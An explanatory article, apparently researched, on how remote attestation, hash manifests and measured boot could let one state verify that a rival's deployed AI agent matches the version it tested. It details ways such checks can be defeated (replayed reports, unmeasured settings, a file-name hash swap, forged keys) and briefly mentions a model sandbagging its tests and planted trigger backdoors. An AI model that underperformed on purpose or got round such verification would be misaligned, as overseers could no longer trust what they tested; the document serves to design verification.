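# Remote attestation that a deployed AI system is the one that was tested

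## What a state would have to prove about its deployed AI

Remote attestation gives someone at a distance evidence of what software a computer is running. The computer records a fingerprint of each thing it loads and signs the record with a secret key inside its processor. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want assurance that nobody has tampered with the programs they run on rented machines. Researchers who study how to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence have proposed a harder use, in which a state would show a rival that its deployed AI system is the one the rival tested.

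Suppose State A has built an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks largely on its own. The model has one trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. At one byte each, they fill one terabyte. Under an agreement with State B, B's specialists test the agent for some weeks at a site both states have inspected, and they find it acceptable. A then installs it on 64 servers in a classified data centre that B's people may not enter. Six months later, B asks A to show that the 64 servers are running the agent that B tested.

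B's results from the test site apply to the agent in the data centre only if nothing that shapes its behaviour has changed since the test. Even a little further training alters the weights and can undo safeguards that earlier training put there. Without changing the weights, A could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task, so that an agent that used to refer doubtful cases to an officer now settles them itself. A could also connect a new tool, so that an agent that B saw drafting orders could then send them, or remove a filter that blocked certain outputs. A could make any of these changes in good faith. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that AI companies often modify their models after outside testers have seen them and before release.

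A model's scaffold is the software around it that turns it into a working system (prompts, tools, memory, filters and control code). A has to account for the whole configuration, which consists of the weights, the scaffold, the software that runs them and all their settings. In computer science terms, A is the prover (the party that makes the claim), and the verifier (the party that checks it) is B or a joint body that acts for both states.

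B might prefer to test the agent again. Scher and Thiergart list repeated testing as an option where testers can reach the deployed model over a network, but B cannot reach a classified one. Even if B could connect, a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and fake the answers, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Visiting the site would not help much either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable instrument for judging in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Establishing which system is running is a narrower problem,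 but it has the same difficulty because a server looks the same whichever terabyte of weights it holds.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation reports

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, turns a terabyte of weights into a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

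The most important property between rivals is that nobody can, in practice, construct two different files with the same hash. A would have a motive to try, because it could then submit one file for testing and deploy the other. A brute-force search would take roughly 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need some ten trillion years. B can therefore keep the 32-byte hash instead of a copy of A's weights. If someone later hashes the deployed weights in a way that B trusts, B can compare the two hashes to tell whether those are the weights it tested.

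The hard part is "a way that B trusts". If A's staff send B the correct 32 bytes every morning, B learns only that the staff have a record of those bytes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* provides a useful contrast.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sets out a design for AI agents that work across several organisations. It includes a monitor that compares the model, each tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the agent if any of them differs. The design was tried in a simulation that left out signatures, on the ground that no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements. That reason does not apply between A and B, where an untrusted party produces all the measurements.

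A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The holder has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder computes the signature from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if the signature was made without the private key.

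Remote attestation puts the private key inside the processor, out of reach of the people who run the machine. An exchange between B and one of A's servers would go roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, it hashes the software and data it loads. Each of these hashes is a measurement.
2. B sends a nonce, a fresh random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor returns an attestation report, which contains the measurements and the nonce and carries a signature from the attestation key in the hardware.
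4. B checks the signature, checks the chip maker's certificate for the key, looks for its own nonce, and compares the measurements with its reference values, the ones it expects for the tested configuration.

In many designs, the attestation report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the TEE, an up-to-date list of expected values, and trust in the chip vendor, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the technique to a much lower-stakes problem.

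### The five parts of the claim

"These servers run what you tested" sounds like one statement. It contains five, and each can be false while the other four are true.

1. A and B fixed the tested configuration exactly. If their record omits a start-up option that disables the filter, A can switch the filter off and every hash will still match. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks gaps of this kind are perhaps the likeliest failure, and points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits that stressed the same weakness.
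2. This machine loaded that configuration. A flawless record in a treaty archive has no effect on a server that started up with different weights.
3. The device that signed the report is genuine. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle sign a report of any measurements at all without possessing the chip.
4. The report is current and still true. A could save a good report in January and send it again in June, which the nonce would expose. It could also reload the server an hour after answering, which the nonce would not.
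5. No other system does the same job unreported. A could keep all 64 servers in perfect order and do the real work on a sixty-fifth. It might not even need another machine, because the software that divides a server into virtual machines can start a second one beside the first, and the first one's report contains nothing about it.

The first part is harder for A and B than for most users of attestation because A's agent is secret. B cannot work out the reference values on its own and has to get them from the test. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), by contrast, the processor certifies the execution of a public program, so any user can read the program and work out what its measurement should be.

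*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment that produced two of these failures separately. The check marked the result as contested when the experimenters altered the measurement that stood for the model, and the nonce check caught a replayed old report. The experiment used a stand-in value instead of a real model's hash, and the paper names a study with real security hardware as the next step. The result therefore supports the logic of the checks but leaves open whether B could rely on the device.

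A report could also come from a genuine device that is the wrong one. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that evidence of a genuine TEE, taken alone, shows only that some TEE somewhere generated the report. B needs evidence that ties the report to the tested configuration and to the 64 servers that run the system.

### The idea in proposals for AI agreements

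Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could require deployed models to run in TEEs, with code that checks that they are the models the other side evaluated. The hardware would hash the weights and code during the evaluation and again in deployment, and sign both hashes for an inspector to compare. In 2024 they considered this mostly solved in principle and one to four years from being feasible. They were much less sure how hard it would be for a state to defeat the scheme on existing chips, and thought that unfixable flaws in those chips could delay it by several years. They add that comparing hashes does not strictly require a TEE, but the comparison is easier to fake without one.

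Baker and colleagues place this kind of check within a larger scheme. They divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals, which apply to the running example like this:

| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | In the case of A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work happened as declared | The 64 servers run the tested configuration |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | The agent passes B's tests |
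| 2.A | Known data centres do no large undeclared work | The classified site runs no second agent |
| 2.B | No large undeclared computing clusters exist | A has no hidden installation elsewhere |

Attestation mainly serves subgoal 1.A, which covers the first four parts of A's claim. The fifth part falls under 2.A and 2.B. Subgoal 1.B concerns the quality of the test. If the model deliberately underperformed when B's specialists tested it, their results would be misleading even if A proved perfectly that it had deployed the same model.

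Baker and colleagues reason that a state that wants to cheat will do so on the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. If state B would detect an altered prompt 95% of the time but a hidden installation only 10% of the time, state A would build the hidden installation. B's chance of detecting the cheating would then be about 10%, however good its attestation.

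The example is also small by the standards of this literature. Its 64 servers, with eight chips each, hold 512 chips in total, while Baker and colleagues write about thousands of AI chips at work for months. They doubt that power meters or whistleblowers would reliably catch misuse on a smaller scale, because a small deployment can fall within a meter's margin of error and needs few people who might report it. They think security features in the chips and taps on the network cables between them might still work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether electricity use can reveal undeclared work, but it has to assume that the declared work ran, since a power meter can't confirm that by itself.

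It is uncertain how soon any of this could support a treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret purposes and that treaties might have to cover those uses. Under those assumptions, they judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after about five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verifiability for AI in weapons even then. A's agent belongs in the more hopeful category because it runs in a data centre, although a military purpose would bring some of the political resistance that rules on AI weapons face.

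### A dishonest landlord and a rival state

Commercial attestation developed around a threat model in which the attacker is the dishonest operator of a rented machine. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft, assumes that this attacker fully controls the host's operating system, network and disks. It also assumes that the processor works as its maker specifies and that the signing keys are safe, and it relies on the cloud provider's own security to prevent physical attacks. MITRE concedes that the framework cannot detect forged measurements if someone has compromised the hardware root of trust.

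The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that the technology aims to make it economically or logically unviable for a machine's owner to get at protected code and data. The consortium acknowledges that nation states may weigh the costs differently. The analysis excludes from its scope long, invasive attacks on the chip, such as those with electron-microscope probes, and attacks during manufacture or when a chip receives its keys.

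ANSSI sorts possible attackers into another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last type includes anyone with enough power to coerce suppliers. Vendors design against the first two types and treat the other two as out of scope. State A could be all of the last three. It administers the servers and owns the building, and its laboratories can take a processor apart at leisure. If the chip maker is under its jurisdiction, A may be able to demand the signing keys. Guards and locked cages help protect a commercial data centre's customers from a rogue technician, but the guards in A's data centre work for A and so would not protect against it.

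Using chips from B's side would not solve the problem, because A would then have to worry about hidden functions that leak its secrets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) start from this deadlock and design a monitoring device that doesn't require both parties to trust any single processor.

Nobody cited here thinks commercial attestation is ready for this use, but opinions differ on how far it falls short. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between the commercial version and one that could withstand a state with physical access is substantial but narrowing.

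Hashing still works when A is the attacker, because A can't find two files with the same hash any more easily than anyone else can. But B can trust the signature only as far as it is confident that A cannot use the key. ANSSI advises cloud customers who face a hostile operator to move to a provider they trust or to run their own hardware under physical protection. B cannot follow that advice, because the machines it needs to know about belong to A.

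## Fixing what was tested: hashes and signatures for weights and scaffold

Before a server can prove that it loaded the tested configuration, A and B need an exact record of what B tested. They would draw it up at the test site while the agent is still running there. This record, called a manifest, lists the hash of every part of the configuration. Both states sign it so that A cannot later disown an entry and B cannot later deny having tested that version.

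The weights make up almost all of the bytes, but much smaller parts can change the agent just as much.

| Part of the configuration | How a change could alter the agent |
|---|---|
| Weight files | Further training can remove a refusal or add a hidden response to a trigger phrase |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones) | An adapter can change the model's behaviour while the main files stay untouched |
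| Number format (how many bits store each weight) | Rounding shifts every calculation slightly and can bring out behaviour that the unrounded model did not show |
| Tokenizer (the table that cuts text into the units the model reads) | An altered table can give the model the unit for "allow" where the user typed "deny" |
| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | The engine can cut off long inputs or insert text of its own |
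| Sampling settings (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) | More randomness makes rare outputs more frequent, including ones that B never saw in testing |
| System prompt | One new sentence can tell the agent to settle doubtful cases itself |
| Tool definitions and permissions | The same "send" tool can reach a test mailbox or a live command network |
| Safety filters | A higher threshold lets through outputs that the filter used to block |
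| Retrieval data (documents in which the agent looks things up) | A revised rulebook changes the agent's decisions |
| Memory | A stored note can work like a second system prompt |
| Feature flags and launch arguments (switches that staff set when they start the software) | One switch can turn off a filter or point the engine to another folder of weights |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a list of this kind in daily use. The service runs AI models inside TEEs so that Meta cannot read the WhatsApp messages they process. Meta submits a hash of each component to a log that Cloudflare, an outside company, maintains. The log has separate categories for operating-system images, application software, models, prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks, and a list of trending topics. Meta keeps the models and prompts themselves private. A's agent would also need an entry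 for its memory. Meta's service doesn't need one because it keeps nothing between requests.

The manifest is also a file, so A and B can hash it. The resulting 32-byte hash identifies the whole configuration and changes if any entry does.

### A hash tree for a terabyte of weights

One hash of the whole terabyte would tell B whether anything had changed. But to check any part of the file against it, someone would have to hash all of it again. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. For A's weights it works as follows:

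1. A cuts the trillion bytes into chunks of 2^20 bytes, or about a megabyte each. This gives about 954,000 chunks.
2. A hashes each chunk, which produces about 954,000 hashes of 32 bytes.
3. A joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves about 477,000.
4. A repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Each round halves the number of hashes. Since 954,000 lies between 2^19 and 2^20, this takes 20 rounds, so the tree has 20 levels above the chunks.

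Only the root goes into the manifest. To prove later that a particular chunk belongs to the tested weights, A presents the chunk and 20 hashes, one from each level. The checker hashes the chunk, joins the result to the hash of its neighbour, hashes the pair, and continues upwards. After 20 rounds the result should equal the root. The 20 hashes take 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. For a model ten times as large, the proof would need four more hashes.

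These spot checks are good at catching widespread changes. If A had altered 1% of the chunks, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, and further training usually alters far more than 1%. But if A had edited a single chunk, the same 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it, so the server should still hash every chunk when it loads the weights. The tree speeds this up too, because it lets many processor cores hash different chunks at once. At a gigabyte a second, one core would need about 17 minutes for the terabyte, while 64 cores could finish in about 16 seconds if the storage supplied data fast enough.

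### Signing schemes in 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a signing format that comes close to what A and B need. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) explains that a signature file lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The bundle can contain weights, configuration files, the tokenizer and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so signing a model doesn't require repackaging it.

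Companies already use the format. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, describes on the group's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) how the model-sharing site Kaggle creates signatures when models are uploaded and checks them on its own servers. Version 1.1 of the signing software came out in October 2025, and as of July 2026, version 1.2 was due soon.

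Version 2 would bring the format closer to a treaty manifest by covering the instruction files that agents read and gathering several signed claims about a model in one file. A claim might give the model's score on a particular evaluation or state that the model is a lower-precision copy of another. Maruseac says the group has not settled the layout. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line. That would be a serious weakness between rivals, since A would have a strong incentive to delete the record of a failed test.

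For B, the useful part of the format is the list of hashes. The signature cannot show that A's servers loaded the listed files.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software packages that went into a system. In a 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's origins without cryptographic verification. The inventory is still useful as a checklist for finding components that have no hash in the manifest. MITRE's public draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), combines bills of materials with vendors' signatures and manifests to build its reference values.

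The Weight Custody Manifest is newer. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it in September as a developer preview, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model's builder encrypts the weights and signs a set of conditions. Before a customer's machine can decrypt the weights, a key broker sends it a fresh challenge and checks its attestation evidence against the conditions. If the evidence fails any condition, the broker withholds the key.

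OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

The standard is also meant to protect a model's builder from the customer who runs it, but here A is both builder and operator and has its own unencrypted copy. B would gain some control if it held part of the decryption key, but A would be very unlikely to let a rival decide whether a classified system can start.

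OPAQUE's other specification, *TRACE v0.1*, covers more of the scaffold. One signed record links the policy an agent ran under, the hardware environment, the class of data and the tools the agent called. The Linux Foundation (2026), which received the specification in August, says that AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped develop it. The first version was a developer preview that could still change.

### Reproducible builds

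A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. B's experts can study the source code that programmers write, but the server runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces from source code. If A showed B clean source code but compiled the binary from different code, the manifest would accurately identify a program whose source code B had never seen.

A reproducible build closes this gap. A and B each compile the same source code with the same compiler, libraries and settings, and get identical binaries. The hashes then match, and B knows that the binary came from the code its experts read. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the date into the file. The manifest must also list the compiler, since a doctored compiler could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

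Gloria Z notes that software builds are usually not fully reproducible, and that AI inference software may be especially hard to reproduce because it is complex and often secret. Many developers settle for a trusted build service that signs a statement of what it compiled. A and B have no build service they both trust, so they would probably have to compile the software side by side at the test site.

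Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) carried out the Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's private AI service before its launch. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describes how an insider could have exploited the lack of reproducible builds. At the time, someone at Meta compiled the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, by hand and stored it in an internal folder. An insider could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. The altered bootloader would have passed every normal test, and its own hash would have gone into the public log as approved. The insider could then have searched for a malicious start-up file whose hash began with the right 4 bytes. This takes about four billion attempts, which one computer can easily do. Meta has since automated its builds and is still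 working towards full reproducibility.

Some inference engines also compile routines for a particular graphics chip while they run, so a hash of the original program does not cover them. Meta's list has a separate category for caches of these routines.

### Matching hashes on different systems

Several of the weaknesses that the auditors found in WhatsApp's measurements arose because the measurement left something out, and none required breaking a hash function. In one case, the system took the measurement before it read a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs pick up when they start. An insider could add a variable that made Linux load a malicious library, and the attestation report would still look correct. In another, the measurement omitted the tables that describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. Hess and colleagues used a false table to invent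 a device that wrote to a memory address of their choice.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Meta fully resolved 16 before launch and partly resolved four. It restricted what environment variables may contain and made its bootloader check the hardware tables.

The firm thinks negative testing, which means checking what happens when an input is wrong, would have caught many of the problems. B could use the same method at the test site by changing each setting in turn and seeing whether the hash changes. Any setting that alters the agent's behaviour but not the hash is missing from the manifest. B should also check that a mismatch stops the agent from starting. When the auditors altered one of WhatsApp's files, the checking program printed an error, but the main service started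 anyway.

Another weakness came from the way Meta combined several hashes into one. To hash a folder of prompts or weights, Meta hashed the contents of each file, put those hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed the result. The names themselves were not part of it. Suppose A did the same and its agent always read its system prompt from a file named "system":

| | Folder that B tested | Folder that A deploys |
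|---|---|---|
| First file by name | "archive": permissive prompt | "system": permissive prompt |
| Second file by name | "system": cautious prompt | "unused": cautious prompt |

Both folders contain the same two texts in the same order, so they have the same hash. The agent that B tested followed the cautious prompt, but the deployed agent follows the permissive prompt.

The auditors rated this issue low severity, and Meta left it unresolved. It replied that these files cannot bring unmeasured code into the system, and that its code reviews and access controls limit the risk. That may be reasonable for a company worried about software that leaks messages, but between A and B the swapped prompt would itself be the violation.

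The OpenSSF format avoids the problem by signing each file's path together with its hash (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). By default, the software skips files belonging to the version-control system Git. A and B would have to agree on every exclusion, since A could otherwise keep a second prompt in an unhashed folder.

The order of the values in the weights matters too. Gloria Z warns that a developer who wants to hide a model's architecture might not fully specify that order. If a scheme sorted the hashes of a model's layers by size, for example, A could swap two layers of the same shape and get the same result.

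Gloria Z also warns against checking weights too early during loading. Developers often train a model with 16-bit weights and then convert them to 8 bits to save memory (quantization). A's model, at one byte per weight, could have started as a two-terabyte file. If the server hashes that file and then converts it, the hash does not cover the numbers the chips use. A could change the rounding method, and in principle it could prepare a model that behaves well until the server rounds its weights. Sharif cites 2025 research in which harmful changes to quantized models passed all the standard security checks. It is safer to hash the converted weights, in the form the chips will use. Otherwise the manifest also has to fix the conversion program and its settings.

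### Keeping short secrets from being guessed

A's system prompt is secret, but a plain manifest would give B its hash. B cannot reverse the hash, but it can guess the prompt, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

Suppose B has learned from a leak that the prompt requires the agent to refer a case to an officer if its confidence is below a certain percentage. B knows every word of the prompt except the number. If it is a whole number from 0 to 100, B needs at most 101 hashes to find it, and a laptop can compute them in a fraction of a second. Even with six unknown percentages there are only about 10^12 combinations, which a machine making a billion guesses a second could try in about 18 minutes. B could then design situations in which the agent's confidence would be just above the threshold, so that no officer reviews them.

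Current practice comes close to this. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp's summary service notes that Cloudflare's logs hold hashes of the service's prompts. The method Hess and colleagues describe is a plain hash of the files' contents, so an outsider who guessed the exact contents of every file could confirm the guess.

A salted commitment prevents this. A commitment is a value that fixes data now, without revealing it, so that someone can check it later. A draws a random 32-byte number *r*, called a salt, and puts it in front of the prompt before hashing:

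C = H(*r* ‖ prompt)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins its two inputs end to end. A puts C in the manifest and keeps *r* secret. To test a guess at the prompt, B would now have to guess *r* as well, which has 2^256 possible values. A is still bound to its prompt, because switching to another would require finding a second salt and prompt with the same hash. If an inspector is later entitled to see the prompt, A reveals it together with *r*, and the inspector recomputes C.

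The server has to store the salt beside the prompt and hash the two together, or its measurement will not match C. The salt should also have a fixed length. Otherwise A could treat the first words of the prompt as part of the salt and present the remainder as the whole prompt. Each secret needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt with one secret would expose the others to guessing. Short files in a hash tree also need their own salts, since the proof for one file contains the hash of its neighbour.

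The hash of a terabyte of secret weights needs no salt, because nobody could guess the weights. But if A's agent used an unmodified published model, B could identify it by hashing every published model and comparing the results with A's hash.

### Changes that A has good reason to make

A hash matches only if the file is identical, so the manifest no longer matches if A's engineers apply a security patch, recompile the engine or convert the weights to a new number format, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether the cause is cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if B treats every mismatch as a violation, but if B accepts every excuse, A can cheat and blame a fault. Cankaya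 wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends by establishing the cause.

Retesting after a planned change makes most sense for the parts that directly shape the agent's behaviour: the weights, adapters, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters. Retesting after every planned change would be simpler, but B's first tests took several weeks, and Meta issues a new version of its base software every week. If A patched its servers that often, B couldn't finish testing one version before the next arrived. Stopping the patches would leave known security holes open.

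For other changes, A and B could keep a list of approved variants, and a server would pass if its configuration matched any of them. Cankaya includes a similar rule in a sample treaty, under which a system would need approval before any deployment, even an internal one. The list should name complete configurations, because if it listed three versions of each of five parts separately, A could combine them in 243 ways, most of which B would never have seen.

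Approvals should also expire. Hess and colleagues found that entries in WhatsApp's log stayed valid indefinitely, so an insider could bring back an old version with a known flaw. Meta's approvals now expire after some weeks for base software and some months for models. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours. A classified network that receives its updates by hand would need approvals that last longer.

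B could approve some variants without repeating the full test. After a recompilation, a reproducible build would let B's experts see exactly which lines of source code had changed. A and B could also run the old and new versions on the same inputs with the same random choices. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produced no difference, B could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such inputs would produce one. This comparison would be unlikely to detect a planted trigger phrase, which random inputs would almost never contain. A new number format is harder to approve this way, because rounding will change some outputs and A could exploit the conversion. B would do better to treat it as a change to the weights and test again.

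A and B cannot hash live data, new memories or the results of tool calls in advance, because these do not exist yet. The manifest can declare that they may vary and set limits on where the data comes from, its format and maximum length, who may write to it, and which program handles it. Meta's fix for environment variables is a small example of this. The variables may still differ between servers, but they can contain only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, and the system rejects names known to be dangerous.

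Such limits are much less effective for text that a language model reads. A note in the agent's memory with the words "settle doubtful cases yourself" contains only ordinary letters. B would have to test the agent with memories and tool results written to mislead it, but B could try only a small sample of what the agent might encounter. A could also record a salted commitment to the memory at regular intervals, so that an inspector could later demand to see what it contained on a particular day. If the agent can do its job without long-term memory, A could erase the memory at every restart, as long as the manifest also fixed how often the servers restart.

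## From power-on to a signed report: measured boot

The manifest lists the files B tested. Each server in A's data centre has to show that it loaded the same files, even though A's staff install its software and could replace any of it. Having a single program hash everything and report the results wouldn't be enough, because A could alter that program too. In measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one and records the result before handing over control, so an altered program's hash is recorded before it can run.

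### The start-up sequence

Following the usual order of start-up that Gloria Z describes, one of A's 64 servers would go through these stages:

1. **Fixed start-up code.** When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program in read-only memory, which A's staff cannot rewrite. This program hashes the firmware.
2. **Firmware.** The firmware switches on the memory, finds the attached devices and hashes the bootloader.
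3. **Bootloader.** The bootloader finds the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls all access to the hardware. It hashes the kernel and its start-up options.
4. **Kernel.** The kernel hashes the inference software before starting it. In Linux, a component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash every program file in this way.
5. **Inference software.** This hashes the weights, the system prompt and the other files in the manifest as it loads them.

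If A divides the server into virtual machines, the hypervisor (the software that does the dividing) adds another stage.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls this layered attestation and stresses that a program must not be able to alter the record of its own hash. A doctored bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware would already have recorded the doctored bootloader's own hash, and B would see that that hash was wrong.

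Nothing hashes the fixed start-up code, because it runs first, so B has to rely on the manufacturer's claim that the code works correctly. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

The weights take longest to hash. Spina and colleagues, in their framework for MITRE, consider hashing model files of more than 100 gigabytes too slow to do at start-up. They would instead store the weights under authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone without the key has changed the encrypted file. This detects tampering by an outsider, but A has the key and could encrypt different weights, which would decrypt without an error. B therefore still needs a hash to compare with the manifest. The delay from hashing may be tolerable if many processor cores share the work.

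### The register update

The server keeps its record in a register, a small storage slot inside protected hardware. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zero, when the power comes on. Software can't write a value of its choice into it, and can only update it by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins its two inputs. For a bootloader, a kernel and the inference software, the register goes through three values:

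V₁ = H(0 ‖ H(bootloader))

V₂ = H(V₁ ‖ H(kernel))

V₃ = H(V₂ ‖ H(inference software))

Real values are 32 bytes long, but two-digit numbers are enough to show how the rule works. In this example, the three components have hashes 12, 47 and 85. Instead of applying the outer H, we multiply the old value by 3, add the component's hash and keep the last two digits.

| What the server records | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
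|---|---|---|---|
| The tested components (12, 47, 85) | 12 | 83 | 34 |
| An altered kernel (12, 48, 85) | 12 | 84 | 37 |
| Kernel and inference software in the opposite order (12, 85, 47) | 12 | 21 | 10 |

B expects 34 and would reject 37 and 10. A change at any stage carries through to the end because every later value depends on it. Loading an extra program after the third stage would change the value again.

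The toy rule is easy to cheat. After loading the altered kernel, A could load a version of the inference software whose hash was 82, and the register would return to 34 (3 × 84 + 82 = 334). With SHA-256, A would need about 2^256 attempts to bring the register back to the value B already had on file.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot also checks each program before it runs, but it uses signatures to decide whether to run the program. If the bootloader lacks a valid signature, the firmware does not start it. Measured boot records the bootloader's hash and starts the bootloader either way.

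Secure boot is of limited use to B. The firmware accepts signatures from a list of keys, and the owner of a server can usually add a key to the list. A could therefore add its own key and sign an altered bootloader. An old bootloader with a known security hole would also pass if its signature was still valid.

Measured boot would show B either change, but it would not stop the altered agent from working in the meantime. Measured boot and secure boot can run together. A has its own reasons to use secure boot, because it helps keep out malicious software that neither state wants on the servers.

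### The Trusted Platform Module and the event log

On many computers, the registers are in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that also holds signing keys. Some manufacturers build the same functions into another chip or into firmware. A TPM has several registers so that different kinds of software do not share one value. According to the firmware project Dasharo's documentation, the firmware mainly uses registers 0 to 7, and registers 8 to 15 are for the operating system.

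The TPM depends on another component to send it the hashes, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, and does not inspect the server. If A's engineers could send it the hashes of the tested software while the server ran something else, the TPM would sign a false record. B therefore has to trust the TPM, the fixed start-up code, and the wiring between the processor and the TPM. Processors with a TEE reduce the risk of a false record by measuring protected software themselves.

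If a register value differs from the expected one, B can't tell from the value alone whether A replaced the kernel or merely changed a clock setting, so the firmware also keeps an event log. It adds an entry each time it hashes something into a register (*TPM Event Log*, Linux kernel documentation). Each entry contains the register's number, the hash, the name of the hash function and data about the event (Mutai, 2025, *Event Log Library*).

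The log for a single machine can be long. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces a log with 136 entries that went into registers, from an ordinary Intel computer running Ubuntu Linux. To check it, B would start each register at its initial value, apply the entries in order and compare the results with the signed register values. A can store the log on an ordinary disk because the results will no longer match if someone deletes or changes any of the hashes. Once the results match, B can look for any entry that differs from its reference values.

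The Ubuntu log also has three informational entries that did not go into any register. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to widely used open-source firmware, says entries like these give the reader extra information, such as the specification version. A could rewrite them without changing any register, so B should not base a decision on them.

The log also includes start-up options. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* notes that GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, records every command it executes and the full line of options it passes to the kernel. If A started the kernel with an option that turned off a protection, B could read that option in the log.

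### The exchange between the two states

RFC 9334 gives standard names to the parties in an attestation. It is an informational document of the IETF, without the formal status of an internet standard. Its roles would fall to A and B roughly as follows:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | Each of A's 64 servers |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
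| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The joint team that signed the manifest at the test site |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | B's specialists or the staff of a joint body |
| Verifier Owner | Sets the rules for the check | A and B together, in the agreement |
| Relying Party | Acts on the result | B's government |
| Relying Party Owner | Decides which results are good enough to act on | B's political leadership |

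A chip maker normally vouches for products it sells to strangers. In this case, the maker would probably be under the jurisdiction of A, B or an ally of one of them, so at least one side would have reason to distrust it.

The exchange for one server then runs in this order:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the server.
2. The TPM, or the processor itself, signs the nonce together with the current register values, using its attestation key.
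3. The server returns this signed report with the event log and a set of certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder.
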